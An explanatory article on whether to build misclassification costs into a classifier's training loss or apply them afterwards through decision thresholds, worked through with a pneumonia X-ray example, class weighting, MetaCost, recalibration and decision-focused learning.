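# Building human preferences into the training loss or applying them to the outputs

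## Predictions, losses and decisions

Ex ante alignment and ex post correction are two ways to make a machine-learning system serve human preferences. Under ex ante alignment, a designer writes those preferences into the training loss, the number that training minimizes. Under ex post correction, the designer trains the model on a loss that ignores the preferences, then applies them to the model's outputs. The choice arises wherever people act on predictions and some mistakes do more harm than others, as in lending, hiring and medical triage. It also arises in language models, but it is most precisely defined for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories.

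A hospital might use a classifier to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The classifier will sometimes raise a false alarm, leading doctors to treat someone whose lungs are fine, and sometimes miss a case, so that a patient who may die of pneumonia goes home. The economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, assume that medical ethics make a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Classifiers of this kind exist; Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described a 121-layer neural network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and outputs the probability that it shows pneumonia.

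### The model, the rule and the utility

Autor and colleagues distinguish between the trained model, the decision rule and the utility function, which people tend to run together when they speak of "the AI" making a diagnosis. The trained model only takes in an X-ray and returns a probability, such as 0.2. A decision rule, which can be a single line of code, then turns the probability into an action, either treating the patient or sending them home. Autor and colleagues call this step post-processing. The people involved have a utility function, which assigns a value to every combination of action and true condition. In the X-ray case, the values are 0 for treating a sick patient, 0 for sending a healthy one home, −1 for a false alarm and −99 for a miss. The utility function affects patients only if somebody uses it to build the model or the rule.

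Since the hospital doesn't know the patient's true condition, it can pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of an action's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For a patient with a 0.2 probability of pneumonia, treatment has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, and sending the patient home has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−99) = −19.8. The hospital should treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. The model and the rule together are aligned, in Autor and colleagues' sense, if they reach the highest expected utility that the X-rays allow.

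### Training

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. The usual method is gradient descent. A program feeds the network some X-rays with known answers, computes the loss by comparing the network's probabilities with those answers, and works out how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. The program then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next X-rays. Rajpurkar and colleagues did this 16 images at a time, on nearly 100,000 images, and cut the step size to a tenth whenever the loss on a separate set of images stopped falling. Their known answers were somewhat indirect, because software had extracted them from radiology reports.

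Patients' lives are not part of that training loop. For a given dataset and network design, the loss alone determines which way the parameters move, so its formula matters a great deal.

### Two losses that reward the true probability

The posterior is the probability of each outcome given the information the model extracts from the case, so it depends on the model as well as the patient. Suppose a network detects a certain faint shadow, and 20 of every 100 patients with the shadow have pneumonia. If the network can't distinguish further among these patients, each has a posterior of 0.2 for pneumonia. A better network might detect finer detail and split the hundred into 20 patients with a posterior of 0.6 and 80 with a posterior of 0.1. The average is still 0.2, but the doctors now know which patients are more likely to have pneumonia.

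The probability of pneumonia that the network prints, *p*, need not equal the posterior probability, *q*. The network's design allows it to print 0.5 for everyone with the shadow. Whether training moves *p* towards *q* depends on the loss, and two common losses do this.

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −log *p* if the patient turns out to have pneumonia and −log(1 − *p*) if not. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 for a sick patient and 0.22 for a healthy one. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A prediction of 0.001 for a sick patient gives a loss of 6.9, and the loss grows without limit as the prediction approaches zero. Brier loss is the squared gap (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds 1. Brier loss began in weather forecasting, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules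 for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 as a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit log loss to I. J. Good in 1952.

A model can't lower its average on either loss by predicting a probability other than *q*. The table shows the average loss at several values of *p* for the patients with the faint shadow, for whom *q* is 0.2. For log loss, the average is 0.2 × (−log *p*) + 0.8 × (−log(1 − *p*)). The last column shows a third loss for comparison, the distance between *p* and *y*.

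| Printed probability *p* | Average log loss | Average Brier loss | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.170 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.526 | 0.170 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

For patients with a one-in-five chance of pneumonia, average log loss and Brier loss are both lowest when the predicted probability *p* is 0.2. But the average absolute difference between *p* and the outcome (1 for pneumonia, 0 otherwise) keeps falling until *p* reaches 0, so a network trained to minimize it would predict 0 for these patients.

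The result for log loss holds for any *q*, not just 0.2. The slope of the average loss with respect to *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is its minimum. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same proof with the sign reversed, as a reward to maximise. For Brier loss, the average is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is also smallest when *p* = *q*.

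A loss with this property is strictly proper. For yes-or-no outcomes, Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, defines a loss as strictly proper if, for every posterior *q*, the expected loss has its lowest value at *p* = *q* and nowhere else. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, with the cut at a probability of 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the cut a prediction falls. Predictions of 0.003 and 0.4 therefore get the same loss for the same outcome, but a hospital that is very worried about missed cases needs to tell patients with those two probabilities apart.

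The literature frames this in terms of honesty because its first subjects were human forecasters. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a forecaster who has no incentive to state anything but her true belief. The same arithmetic works mechanically on a network, where honesty is not at issue. If a network's last step converts a raw score into a probability *p* between 0 and 1, as CheXNet's does, the slope of log loss with respect to the raw score is *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. Suppose the network outputs 0.1 for each of the hundred patients with the shadow. The 20 sick patients each push the score up with a strength of 0.9, for a total of 18, and the 80 healthy ones each push it down with a strength of 0.1, for a total of 8, so the score rises. When the probability reaches 0.2, both totals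 are 16 and the score stops rising.

(CheXNet's pneumonia version did not in fact use plain log loss. Rajpurkar and colleagues added class weighting, a multiplier on the penalty for every example of a class, computed from how rare pneumonia was in their data. Their version for fourteen diseases left the weights out.)

### Calibration

A model that outputs the true posteriors is calibrated, which means that of all the patients to whom it gives a 0.2 probability of pneumonia, a fifth have it. A strictly proper loss reaches its minimum only when the predictions are calibrated, which is the main reason statisticians recommend such losses. But real training uses limited data and stops short of this minimum, so engineers often check a trained network's calibration and correct it if necessary.

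Calibration also doesn't guarantee that predictions are useful. In the X-ray data on which Autor and colleagues trained their models, about 0.3 percent of the images carried the pneumonia label. A model that predicted 0.003 for every patient in such a population would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making predictions as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. A strictly proper loss rewards sharpness as well as calibration. For example, splitting the hundred shadow patients into groups with predicted probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 lowers the average Brier loss from 0.16 to 0.12.

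### The decision threshold

Suppose now that the hospital has a calibrated model, and a patient's probability of pneumonia is *q*. Treating is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false alarm. Sending the patient home is a mistake only if the patient is sick, so its expected cost is *q* times the cost of a miss. Treatment is the better choice when

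(1 − *q*) × cost of a false alarm < *q* × cost of a miss.

Collecting the terms in *q* on one side gives

*q* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. With costs of 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, it is 1/100, so the hospital should treat anyone whose probability of pneumonia is above 1 percent. Among 100 patients exactly at the threshold, on average one has pneumonia. Treating them all produces 99 false alarms and sending them all home produces one miss, so either policy has a total cost of 99.

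The formula goes back at least to Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is still central to computer-science work on this subject. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. He also points out that a yes-or-no decision depends on a single number, however many entries the table of costs has. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold at 1 percent because only their ratio matters. Correct decisions can have costs too. If treatment is unpleasant even for the sick, the cost of a miss is the cost of leaving a sick patient untreated minus the cost of treating one (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020, *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*).

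When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Software often uses this threshold by default. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* notes that the popular programming library's classifiers cut at 0.5 by default and that this is most likely not optimal for the task. Researchers also treat the two errors as equally bad whenever they judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. In the X-ray case, the default would mean sending home a patient with a 40 percent chance of pneumonia, at an expected loss of 39.6, compared with 0.6 for treatment.

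Doctors often use the formula in reverse, choosing a threshold and working out how much worse than a false alarm it implies a miss is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to operate extensively when that probability is above 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one justified by a malignant tumour. When clinicians from different countries discussed the matter, their thresholds ranged from 5 to 40 percent. A 5 percent threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while a 40 percent threshold implies that it is only one and a half times as bad. The clinicians were looking at the same probabilities but disagreed about values,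 so more tumour data would not settle the disagreement.

A threshold works well only if the probabilities it is applied to are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking of the patients would not change, so the model would score the same on any measure based on ranking alone. But a surgeon who kept the old threshold would now advise even the women at the highest risk against the extensive operation. The X-ray hospital is even more vulnerable to inaccurate probabilities because its threshold is 1 percent, where a small absolute error can flip the decision.

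A network trained on log loss or Brier loss would aim at the same probabilities whether a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, twice as bad or half as bad, because neither loss includes that ratio. If the hospital is to act on its own values, the designer has to include the factor of 99 somewhere. The designer can put it into the loss, where it affects every step of gradient descent, or leave it out of training and put it into the decision rule, by lowering the cut-off from 50 percent to 1 percent. The question is which option is better for the patients.

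## The two places where human preferences can enter

In ex ante alignment, human preferences help determine the model's parameters, whereas in ex post correction the parameters are the same whatever the preferences are.

A method's approach can be identified by whether the model must be retrained when the preferences change. Suppose the hospital now decides that a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The method is ex ante alignment if using the new number means training the model again, and ex post correction if the old model will do. Petrides and Verbeke sort dozens of methods along similar lines, by whether costs enter before, during or after training, and note which ones need a new model when the costs change.

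### Sorting the common methods

Class weighting is ex ante alignment because it builds human preferences into the training loss. The designer multiplies the loss on every X-ray from a sick patient by 99, which makes each of those X-rays contribute 99 times as much to the gradient. If the hospital later prefers a factor of 20, it has to retrain the model from the start, because the new factor would have changed every step of gradient descent.

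Resampling leaves the loss formula alone and changes the data. In undersampling, the designer throws away some examples of the common class, and in oversampling, the designer adds examples of the rare one. Elkan worked out how far to go. Suppose a model's software cuts at a probability of *c*, and the hospital wants to cut at a true probability of *t*. The designer should multiply the number of negative examples by

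*t* / (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) / *c*.

For a cut-off of one half and a target of 1 percent, the factor is 1/99. Out of 100,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, the designer would keep all 300 and only about 1,007 of the other 99,700, which wastes a lot of data. Copying each sick patient's X-ray 99 times avoids the waste, but Petrides and Verbeke warn that duplication risks overfitting, where a model fits peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Both forms of resampling are also ex ante alignment, because the number 99 shapes the training data and changing it requires a new dataset and a new model.

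MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, changes the training labels. According to *THORS* (Tian and Zhang, 2018), the program draws many random samples from the training set, trains a model on each, and combines the models' votes into a probability for every training example. It then gives each example the label with the lowest expected cost and trains one final model on the relabelled data. If a missed case of pneumonia counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, an X-ray with a 2 percent chance of pneumonia gets the label "pneumonia" even if that patient was healthy. The final model therefore learns to predict which patients the hospital should treat rather than which are sick.

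People classify MetaCost differently. Petrides and Verbeke list it among the methods where costs enter after training, presumably because the relabelling step applies costs to the outputs of trained models. According to the documentation for one implementation, the University of Waikato's *Metacost*, its results should be similar to those from averaging many models and then choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. MetaCost's advantage is that it produces a single model, which is faster to run and may be easier to interpret. But it is ex ante alignment by the retraining test, because that single model has the factor of 99 in its parameters and, as Autor and colleagues point out, has to be retrained whenever the costs change.

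Moving the decision threshold is the simplest ex post correction. The hospital raises the threshold from 1 percent to 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, and keeps the network. The threshold doesn't have to come from the cost formula. Tian and Zhang's own method sorts a held-out set of cases by the model's score and picks the cut-off that would have minimized the total cost of mistakes on those cases, so it works even if the scores aren't probabilities. This method does use the costs in fitting, but it fits only the threshold, which is outside the model. If the costs change, the program searches the same sorted list again.

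Recalibration adjusts a model's outputs without adding human preferences. An engineer takes cases that the model hasn't trained on, compares its predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurred, and fits a curve from one to the other. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. The model's parameters stay the same. A hospital would fit the same curve whether it minded both errors equally or one more than the other. Recalibration prepares the probabilities for ex post correction.

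Language models are harder to sort because their developers train them in stages. Developers first train a base model to predict text. Many then train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements, and use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is ex ante alignment because it changes the language model's parameters, and developers who changed their minds about what makes a good answer would have to do it again. This is true even though companies call the stage "post-training" and the preferences enter after the base model exists. Gans describes RLHF as a setting where preference embedding is "literal". Developers would be applying the same preferences ex post if they instead left the model unchanged, drew several outputs and showed the user the one with the highest score.

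### The best prediction under a utility-weighted loss

To compare the two approaches, we need to know what a model should output when its loss includes preferences. Autor and colleagues derive this for any number of conditions, as long as no utility is negative and every condition has some action with a positive utility. The hospital's utilities of 0, −1 and −99 don't meet these requirements, but we can add 99 to both outcomes for a sick patient and 1 to both outcomes for a healthy one. This raises the value of treating and of sending home by the same amount, so it never changes which is better. Treating a sick patient is now worth 99, sending a healthy one home is worth 1, and both errors are worth 0.

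Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the utility of action *a* when the true condition is *y*, and let *L*(*p*, *y*) be a strictly proper loss such as log loss. Each action corresponds to the condition it suits, so treating means acting as if the patient has pneumonia. For a patient whose true condition is *y*, the utility-weighted loss is

Σₐ *u*(*a*, *y*) × *L*(*p*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the actions. For a sick patient only treatment has any utility, so the loss is 99 times the ordinary loss. For a healthy patient it is 1 times the ordinary loss. In this case the utility-weighted loss is the same thing as class weighting, but the formula also covers utilities that class weights can't express, such as three diseases where some mix-ups are worse than others.

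Autor and colleagues' first theorem is that the best prediction under this loss is the normalised expected utility. For each action, the model should print

expected utility of that action / sum of the expected utilities of all the actions,

with the expectations taken at the posterior *q*.

The proof starts from the average loss at the posterior, which is a double sum over conditions and actions. Grouping the terms by action leaves each *L*(*p*, *a*) multiplied by Σ *q*(*y*) × *u*(*a*, *y*), which is the expected utility of *a*. The result is an ordinary average loss with expected utilities in place of probabilities. Dividing them all by their total makes them sum to 1 and doesn't move the minimum. Since *L* is strictly proper, its average is lowest when the prediction equals the probabilities used as weights, which here are the normalised expected utilities.

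So the action with the largest printed number has the highest expected utility. With more than two conditions there is no single threshold, but choosing the largest number still works, as does computing the expected utilities directly from an unweighted model's posterior.

The way the designer writes the utilities can change the printed numbers without changing the decisions. If the hospital had added 99 to all four utilities, a patient with no chance of pneumonia would get 49.75 percent, and a patient with a 1 percent chance would get 50 percent. The cut-off would be in the same place, but the model would have to distinguish those patients using a difference of only a quarter of a percentage point.

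### The calculation at 99 to 1

Suppose the class weights are *w*₁ for pneumonia and *w*₀ for no pneumonia. The expected utility of treating is *w*₁*q*, and the expected utility of sending the patient home is *w*₀(1 − *q*). The theorem then gives the printed probability, or report, as

*p* = *w*₁*q* / (*w*₁*q* + *w*₀(1 − *q*)).

For log loss, this is easy to check with calculus. The average weighted loss is −*w*₁*q* log *p* − *w*₀(1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Its slope is −*w*₁*q*/*p* + *w*₀(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero at that *p*. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of pneumonia divided by the probability of no pneumonia. Weighting at 99 to 1 multiplies the odds by 99.

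| Posterior *q* | Report *p* | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0% | Send home |
| 0.3% | 23.0% | Send home |
| 1% | 50% | Either |
| 10% | 91.7% | Treat |
| 20% | 96.1% | Treat |
| 50% | 99% | Treat |

The patients with the faint shadow are in the 20 percent row. The 20 sick patients now push the score up 99 times as strongly as before, and this balances the downward push of the 80 healthy patients only when the network outputs 96.1 percent.

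A cut-off of one half on the report is therefore equivalent to a cut-off of 1 percent on the posterior. More generally, the report is at least one half when *w*₁*q* ≥ *w*₀(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* ≥ *w*₀ / (*w*₀ + *w*₁). If the weights are in the same ratio as the costs, this last value is the decision threshold again.

Gans uses this to show that the two approaches give the same expected payoff. They could differ only in the posterior cutoff that separates patients to treat from patients to send home, and with matching weights the cutoff is the same. The payoffs are equal for any mix of easy and difficult patients, as long as the posteriors are the same under both approaches.

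The designer can also split the factor of 99 between the two places. By Elkan's formula, a hospital that trains with weights of 9 to 1 and sets the cut-off on the report at 1/12 still treats everyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 1 percent, because that cut-off contributes the remaining factor of 11. But a hospital that mistakenly applied the full factor twice, by training at 99 to 1 and then setting the cut-off at 1 percent, would treat everyone whose chance was above 1 in 9,802.

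Class weights can also encode a preference that nobody chose. Engineers often weight each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, as in CheXNet, because one class is rare. With those weights, a cut-off of one half on the model's reported probability is equivalent to a cut-off at the base rate on the posterior. If 0.3 percent of the X-rays show pneumonia, the hospital then acts as if a miss were about 332 times as bad as a false alarm. The engineer got this ratio by counting X-rays, though it might be right for some disease.

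### Recovering the posterior

Anyone who knows the class weights can undo them by dividing each reported probability by its class's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, if the weights are 99 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia, and the reported probabilities are 91.7 percent and 8.3 percent, dividing gives 0.93 and 8.3. Rescaling these recovers the posterior probability of pneumonia, 10 percent.

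Autor and colleagues' second theorem extends this to other utility functions. The utilities form a matrix *U*, with a row for each action and a column for each condition. If *q* is the posterior, the best weighted prediction *p* is *Uq*, rescaled to sum to 1. If *U* has an inverse, *q* is *U*⁻¹*p*, rescaled in the same way.

This arithmetic assumes that a trained network outputs the scores that the theory predicts. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested the assumption on 112,120 chest X-rays in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. They trained networks with weights of 1 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, and averaged the scores of 80 networks for each image. They sorted the scores into ten groups and plotted each group's average score against its actual pneumonia rate. Only the equal weights produced calibrated scores. The other scores were close to the curve that the formula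 predicts, and inverting the formula brought them close to the true rates. I think this is good evidence for averaged networks but weaker evidence for single ones, because Caplin and colleagues think the averaging probably helped.

The formula can fail for other kinds of model. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared several methods on five datasets, using models that combine many decision trees. Class weighting raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 5.2 to 5.8 percentage points, much less than the formula would suggest. One likely reason is that large collections of trees can fit their training data almost perfectly, and a model that is nearly certain about every training example has little room to inflate its probabilities. Inverting the formula would then make the probabilities worse.

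Undersampling should distort the reports just as weighting does, because the model learns probabilities that would be correct in a population with higher odds of the disease. The same kind of correction fixes this distortion. That correction doesn't work for SMOTE, a form of oversampling that creates new examples by blending similar real ones. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing both what the rare class looks like and how common it is. Platt scaling, which doesn't rely on a formula for the distortion, cut the average gap after SMOTE from 6.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

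Some utility matrices have no inverse. This can't happen with two conditions and two actions if the right action is always worth more than the wrong one, but it can with three conditions. Suppose pneumonia comes in strains A and B, and one antibiotic cures both, so the designer gives both diagnoses the same utility for either strain. One patient has a 2 percent chance of strain A and an 8 percent chance of strain B, and another has the reverse. With the utilities still at 99 and 1, the best weighted prediction is the same for both patients: 47.8 percent for each strain and 4.3 percent for no pneumonia, so the two patients can't be told apart from those numbers. An engineer could look up how often each strain occurs among patients with that prediction, but this would give only the group average.

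The hospital loses nothing by this while the antibiotic works on both strains. If strain B becomes resistant, the hospital needs to tell the strains apart and has to train a new model. A model that reported posteriors would have worked before and after the change, since anyone can calculate the weighted prediction from the posterior, but the reverse isn't always possible. Even when it is, rounding can cause a milder version of the same problem. With a 99 to 1 weighting, a prediction displayed as 99 percent could come from any posterior between about 40 and 67 percent.

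When the inverse exists, a hospital whose network was trained with a 99-to-1 preference can switch to 20 to 1 without retraining, by setting the threshold on the network's output at 83 percent. The hospital would then be applying ex post correction to a model that still has the old preferences in its parameters. The retraining test classifies methods, and a single system can use both kinds.

### Elkan's advice and what it leaves open

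In 2001, the most common way to make a classifier account for misclassification costs was to rebalance the training set. Elkan published the general formula for doing this correctly that year, but recommended against it for the standard methods he examined. He advised readers to "learn a classifier from the training set as given" and apply the costs when making decisions, after smoothing the probabilities or adjusting the threshold on data if necessary.

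Elkan's reasons were specific to those methods. He describes a Bayesian classifier as modeling the examples of each class separately, then combining the models using the frequency of each class, so removing healthy patients changes little besides the frequency. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and Elkan proved that under one rule for choosing the questions, the class balance doesn't affect which ones are chosen. He expected the effect to be small under other common rules. Pruning, which cuts branches that don't improve accuracy, was an exception. When one class was rare, a popular program often pruned the whole tree to a single node that gave every case the common label, so Elkan's solution was not to prune.

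These arguments don't carry over to a deep neural network, where the loss affects every parameter. According to Caplin and colleagues, Foster Provost had already asked in 2000 whether reweighting or resampling changes what a model learns or only how its outputs represent what it has learned. The equivalence result covers only the second possibility. If two models have the same posteriors and each is used with the right cut-off, patients get the same treatment whether the factor of 99 was applied in the loss or to the outputs. Gans concludes that any real difference in payoff must come from the posteriors, and so from what the model learns when trained on each loss.

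## The argument for training on the human's objective

Engineers who train on the human's objective usually expect this to improve performance on that objective, because the objective then informs what the model learns. Autor and colleagues call this expectation the aligned learning premise. The equivalence result assumed the same posteriors under both approaches. If the premise is true, the posteriors differ, and patients do better when the factor of 99 is in the loss.

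Autor and colleagues think the premise is often false, but they can see why people believe it. Utility-weighted losses have improved results on benchmark datasets, and they reflect the trade-offs that doctors and lenders face. The idea also has a basis in decision theory. Gans credits Granger and Machina with showing in 2006 that every decision problem comes with its own loss, which is the utility people give up by acting on a forecast instead of on perfect information. Gans finds this compelling as a way to judge forecasts from a fixed method, where a new loss changes the ranking of the forecasts but not the information in them. In machine learning, the loss also affects what information the forecasts contain.

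### The premises

The best argument for the aligned learning premise has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can't learn everything about its cases.
2. Its errors differ in how much harm they do.
3. During training, only the loss determines which errors the model learns to avoid.
4. So the loss should include the harm.

The argument depends on the first premise because, as Autor and colleagues point out, a model that learned perfectly would need only an adjustment to its outputs to reach the highest possible utility. Real models have limited data and parameters, so a better fit for some patients can mean a worse fit for others. The second premise is true by assumption in the X-ray case. The third is true of gradient descent once the designer has fixed the data and the network.

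The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. The premises show that the loss affects which errors remain, but not that including the costs in the loss changes those errors for the better. Autor and colleagues argue that weighting can instead reduce how much the loss rewards learning. Still, the argument does work in some cases.

### Three types of patient

Suppose three types of patient are equally common and have pneumonia probabilities of 0.2, 3 and 10 percent. The model is so simple that it can only sort patients into two groups, so it must assign two of the types their average probability. A miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the hospital should treat the 3 and 10 percent types and send the 0.2 percent type home.

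| Type the model isolates | Average log loss | Average log loss weighted 99 to 1 | Patients treated | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.1631 | 2.172 | All | 0.956 |
| 0.2 percent | 0.1651 | 2.048 | 3 and 10 percent types | 0.689 |
| 3 percent | 0.1792 | 2.479 | All | 0.956 |

Ordinary log loss is lowest when the model separates the 10 percent type from the other two. Those two then share a posterior of 1.6 percent, which is above the 1 percent threshold, so the hospital treats everyone. It misses no sick patients, but 95.6 percent of the people it treats are healthy and don't need treatment.

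Log loss weighted 99 to 1 is lowest when the model separates the 0.2 percent type from the other two. The hospital sends those patients home, at an expected cost of 0.002 × 99 = 0.198 each, and treats the others, at expected costs of 0.97 and 0.90. The average is 0.689, which is 28 percent lower than if it treated everyone. A model that separated all three types couldn't improve on this, because the hospital would treat the same people.

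Ex post correction can't fix the model trained on ordinary log loss. If the hospital raised its threshold above 1.6 percent, it would send the 3 percent type home along with the 0.2 percent type, and the average cost would rise to 1.356. The model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but training sacrificed the distinction the hospital needs for a log loss about 1 percent lower.

With different numbers, however, training with the hospital's own weights makes the hospital worse off. Suppose the hospital decides that a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so that the threshold is about 4.8 percent. Now the 3 percent type should go home, and the useful distinction is between 3 and 10 percent. Ordinary log loss still isolates the 10 percent type, which is now the right choice, and the cost is 0.513 per patient. Log loss weighted 20 to 1 still isolates the 0.2 percent type, because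 that split has the lower loss (1.069 against 1.083). The 3 and 10 percent types then share a posterior of 6.5 percent, so the hospital treats both, and the cost rises to 0.637 per patient.

The weights fail here because a weighted log loss still measures the accuracy of a probability, not the cost of a decision. It rewards the model for distinguishing between patients whom the hospital would treat alike. A defender of the aligned learning premise can reply that class weighting is a poor way to follow it, and that the designer should train on the cost of the decisions. That would isolate the right type at both cost ratios.

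### Training on the cost of decisions

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to. Most of the research comes from operations research, the mathematical study of problems such as routing, stock control and investment. In these problems, a program called a solver turns predictions into a plan.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed the best-known loss of this kind. In their setting, a decision *w* has to satisfy some known constraints, such as forming a complete route from a depot to a customer. Its cost is *c*·*w*, where *c* is a list of unknown unit costs, such as the travel time on each road. A model predicts the list as *ĉ*, and a solver finds the decision *w*\*(*ĉ*) that would be cheapest if the prediction were correct. The "smart predict, then optimize" loss, or SPO loss, is

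*c*·*w*\*(*ĉ*) − *c*·*w*\*(*c*),

which is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. This difference is also known as regret. In the X-ray case, the regret is 0 for a correct decision, 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the SPO loss with two roads between the same two places. A planner sees one number, such as the level of traffic, and must choose the faster road. The true travel times are curved functions of that number, but the model can only fit a straight line for each road. Least squares, the standard method of minimizing the squared prediction errors, produces lines that follow the 20 data points closely but cross at the wrong traffic level, so the planner takes the slower road over a range of traffic levels. The lines trained on the SPO loss fit the data poorly, but they cross in the right place, and the planner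 makes no mistakes on the training data.

A drawback of the strange-looking lines is that their predicted times can be far from the real ones. The SPO loss depends only on which road the model predicts to be faster, so doubling all the predicted times wouldn't change it. If a third road opened, the planner could compare its travel time with the least-squares predictions but not with the SPO ones. By the retraining test, decision-focused learning is a thorough form of ex ante alignment, since both the constraints on the decision and the costs shape the parameters.

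Training on decisions also changes which data is worth collecting. In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mo Liu (2026) argues that it's a mistake to collect new data simply where predictions are most uncertain. For the X-ray hospital, it makes little difference whether a patient's probability of pneumonia is 40 or 60 percent, because both are far above the threshold.

### Getting a gradient through the solver

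The SPO loss is hard to train on because gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to determine which way to move the parameters, and this slope is zero almost everywhere. If a patient's predicted probability rises from 5 to 6 percent, the hospital treats them either way and the loss stays the same. The loss changes only at the treatment threshold, where it jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that zero-one loss is a special case of the SPO loss, so minimizing the SPO loss is at least as hard as minimizing the number of classification errors, which is computationally intractable in many settings.

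Their solution is a substitute, the SPO+ loss, which is never smaller than the SPO loss and has no misleading local minima with respect to the prediction. It is

max over *w* of (*c* − 2*ĉ*)·*w* + 2*ĉ*·*w*\*(*c*) − *c*·*w*\*(*c*).

A program can compute a usable slope for this loss, 2(*w*\*(*c*) − *w*\*(2*ĉ* − *c*)), by running the solver. Suppose the two roads really take 10 and 12 minutes, and the model predicts 13 and 11. The planner takes the second road and loses 2 minutes. To find the slope, the program calculates 2*ĉ* − *c*, which is 16 and 10, and runs the solver on those times. The solver picks the second road, but the first is best at the true times. The slope is therefore +2 for the first road's predicted time and −2 for the second's, so gradient descent lowers the first prediction and raises the second. The updates stop when the first road's predicted time is a minute shorter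 than the second's, which is half the true gap.

Another method smooths the decision so that a small change in the predictions causes a small change in the plan. For example, the program might send 60 percent of the traffic down one road and 40 percent down the other when their predicted times are close. It can then multiply three slopes together: how the cost changes with the plan, how the plan changes with the predictions, and how the predictions change with the parameters. The second slope is unusual, and *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes smoothing methods that get it from differentiable solvers such as cvxpylayers, which calculate how the solution of an optimization problem responds to its inputs.

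*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) instead starts from the gradient of the ordinary squared error and removes the components of the prediction error that don't affect the decision. For example, if the predicted travel times for both roads are five minutes too high, the error doesn't change which road looks faster, so training can ignore it.

These techniques can be slow. With SPO+, the program has to run the solver at every step for each training example it uses. Substitutes and smoothed versions can also differ from the true regret, so a designer who chooses decision-focused learning often still trains on an approximation of the objective.

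### When estimating first wins

The alternative to decision-focused learning is to fit the predictions as accurately as possible and then pass them to the solver. This is the same approach as ex post correction. It can need much less data, even though the training ignores what the predictions are for.

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows why with a small example. A planner chooses between two options with expected costs of *x* and −*x*, where *x* is a known feature uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The best rule is to switch options at *x* = 0. The model already has the right slope and only needs to learn the switching point. If the learned point is off by *θ*, the average regret is *θ*²/2.

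Under least squares, every observed cost shifts the estimate, wherever it lies, so the noise averages out. With *n* observations and a noise variance of σ², the expected regret is σ²/(2*n*). Integrated training uses only the total cost of the decisions on the training data. That total changes only when the switching point moves past an observation, so every point between two neighbouring observations gives the same total. Even without noise, integrated training can't find the switching point exactly, whereas least squares can.

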